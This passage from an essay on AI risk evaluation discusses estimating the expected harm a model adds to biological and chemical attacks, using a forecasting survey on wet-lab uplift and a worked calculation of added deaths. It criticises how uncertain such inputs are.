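### Counting expected harm

The remaining option is to estimate how much a model adds to expected harm, using the earlier formula for groups, chances and casualties. This would measure help for beginners and skilled groups on the same scale.

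In a similar exercise in biology, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity and virology specialists and forecasters with good track records. They asked how likely it was that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3 percent. It rose to 0.7 percent when respondents imagined a new trial in which 25 percent of beginners succeeded with AI models and 5 percent succeeded without them.

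A fivefold gain in the laboratory therefore meant a little more than twice the risk, because an attacker faces many obstacles besides laboratory work. If the outbreak killed exactly 100,000 people, the added expected harm would be

(0.007 − 0.003) × 100,000 = 400

deaths. A company could compare a number like this with the benefits of a release or the cost of stronger safeguards, which it can't do with "material uplift".

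The inputs, however, are guesses. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasters' estimates ranged from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a factor of 200. The forecasters also overestimated how many people with models would complete the core tasks in the trial. The median forecast was 27 percent, and the actual figure was 5.2 percent. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were the furthest off. The forecasters' estimates converged after they learned the result and saw one another's forecasts, which suggests that good trials make such estimates better, or at least more similar.

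The inputs would be even worse for chemical weapons, because nobody knows how many groups have a crude weapon or what effect a better product would have. A company that wanted to release a model could probably find defensible numbers that allowed it. This would be harder if the company had to publish its assumptions before testing and report a range instead of a single number.
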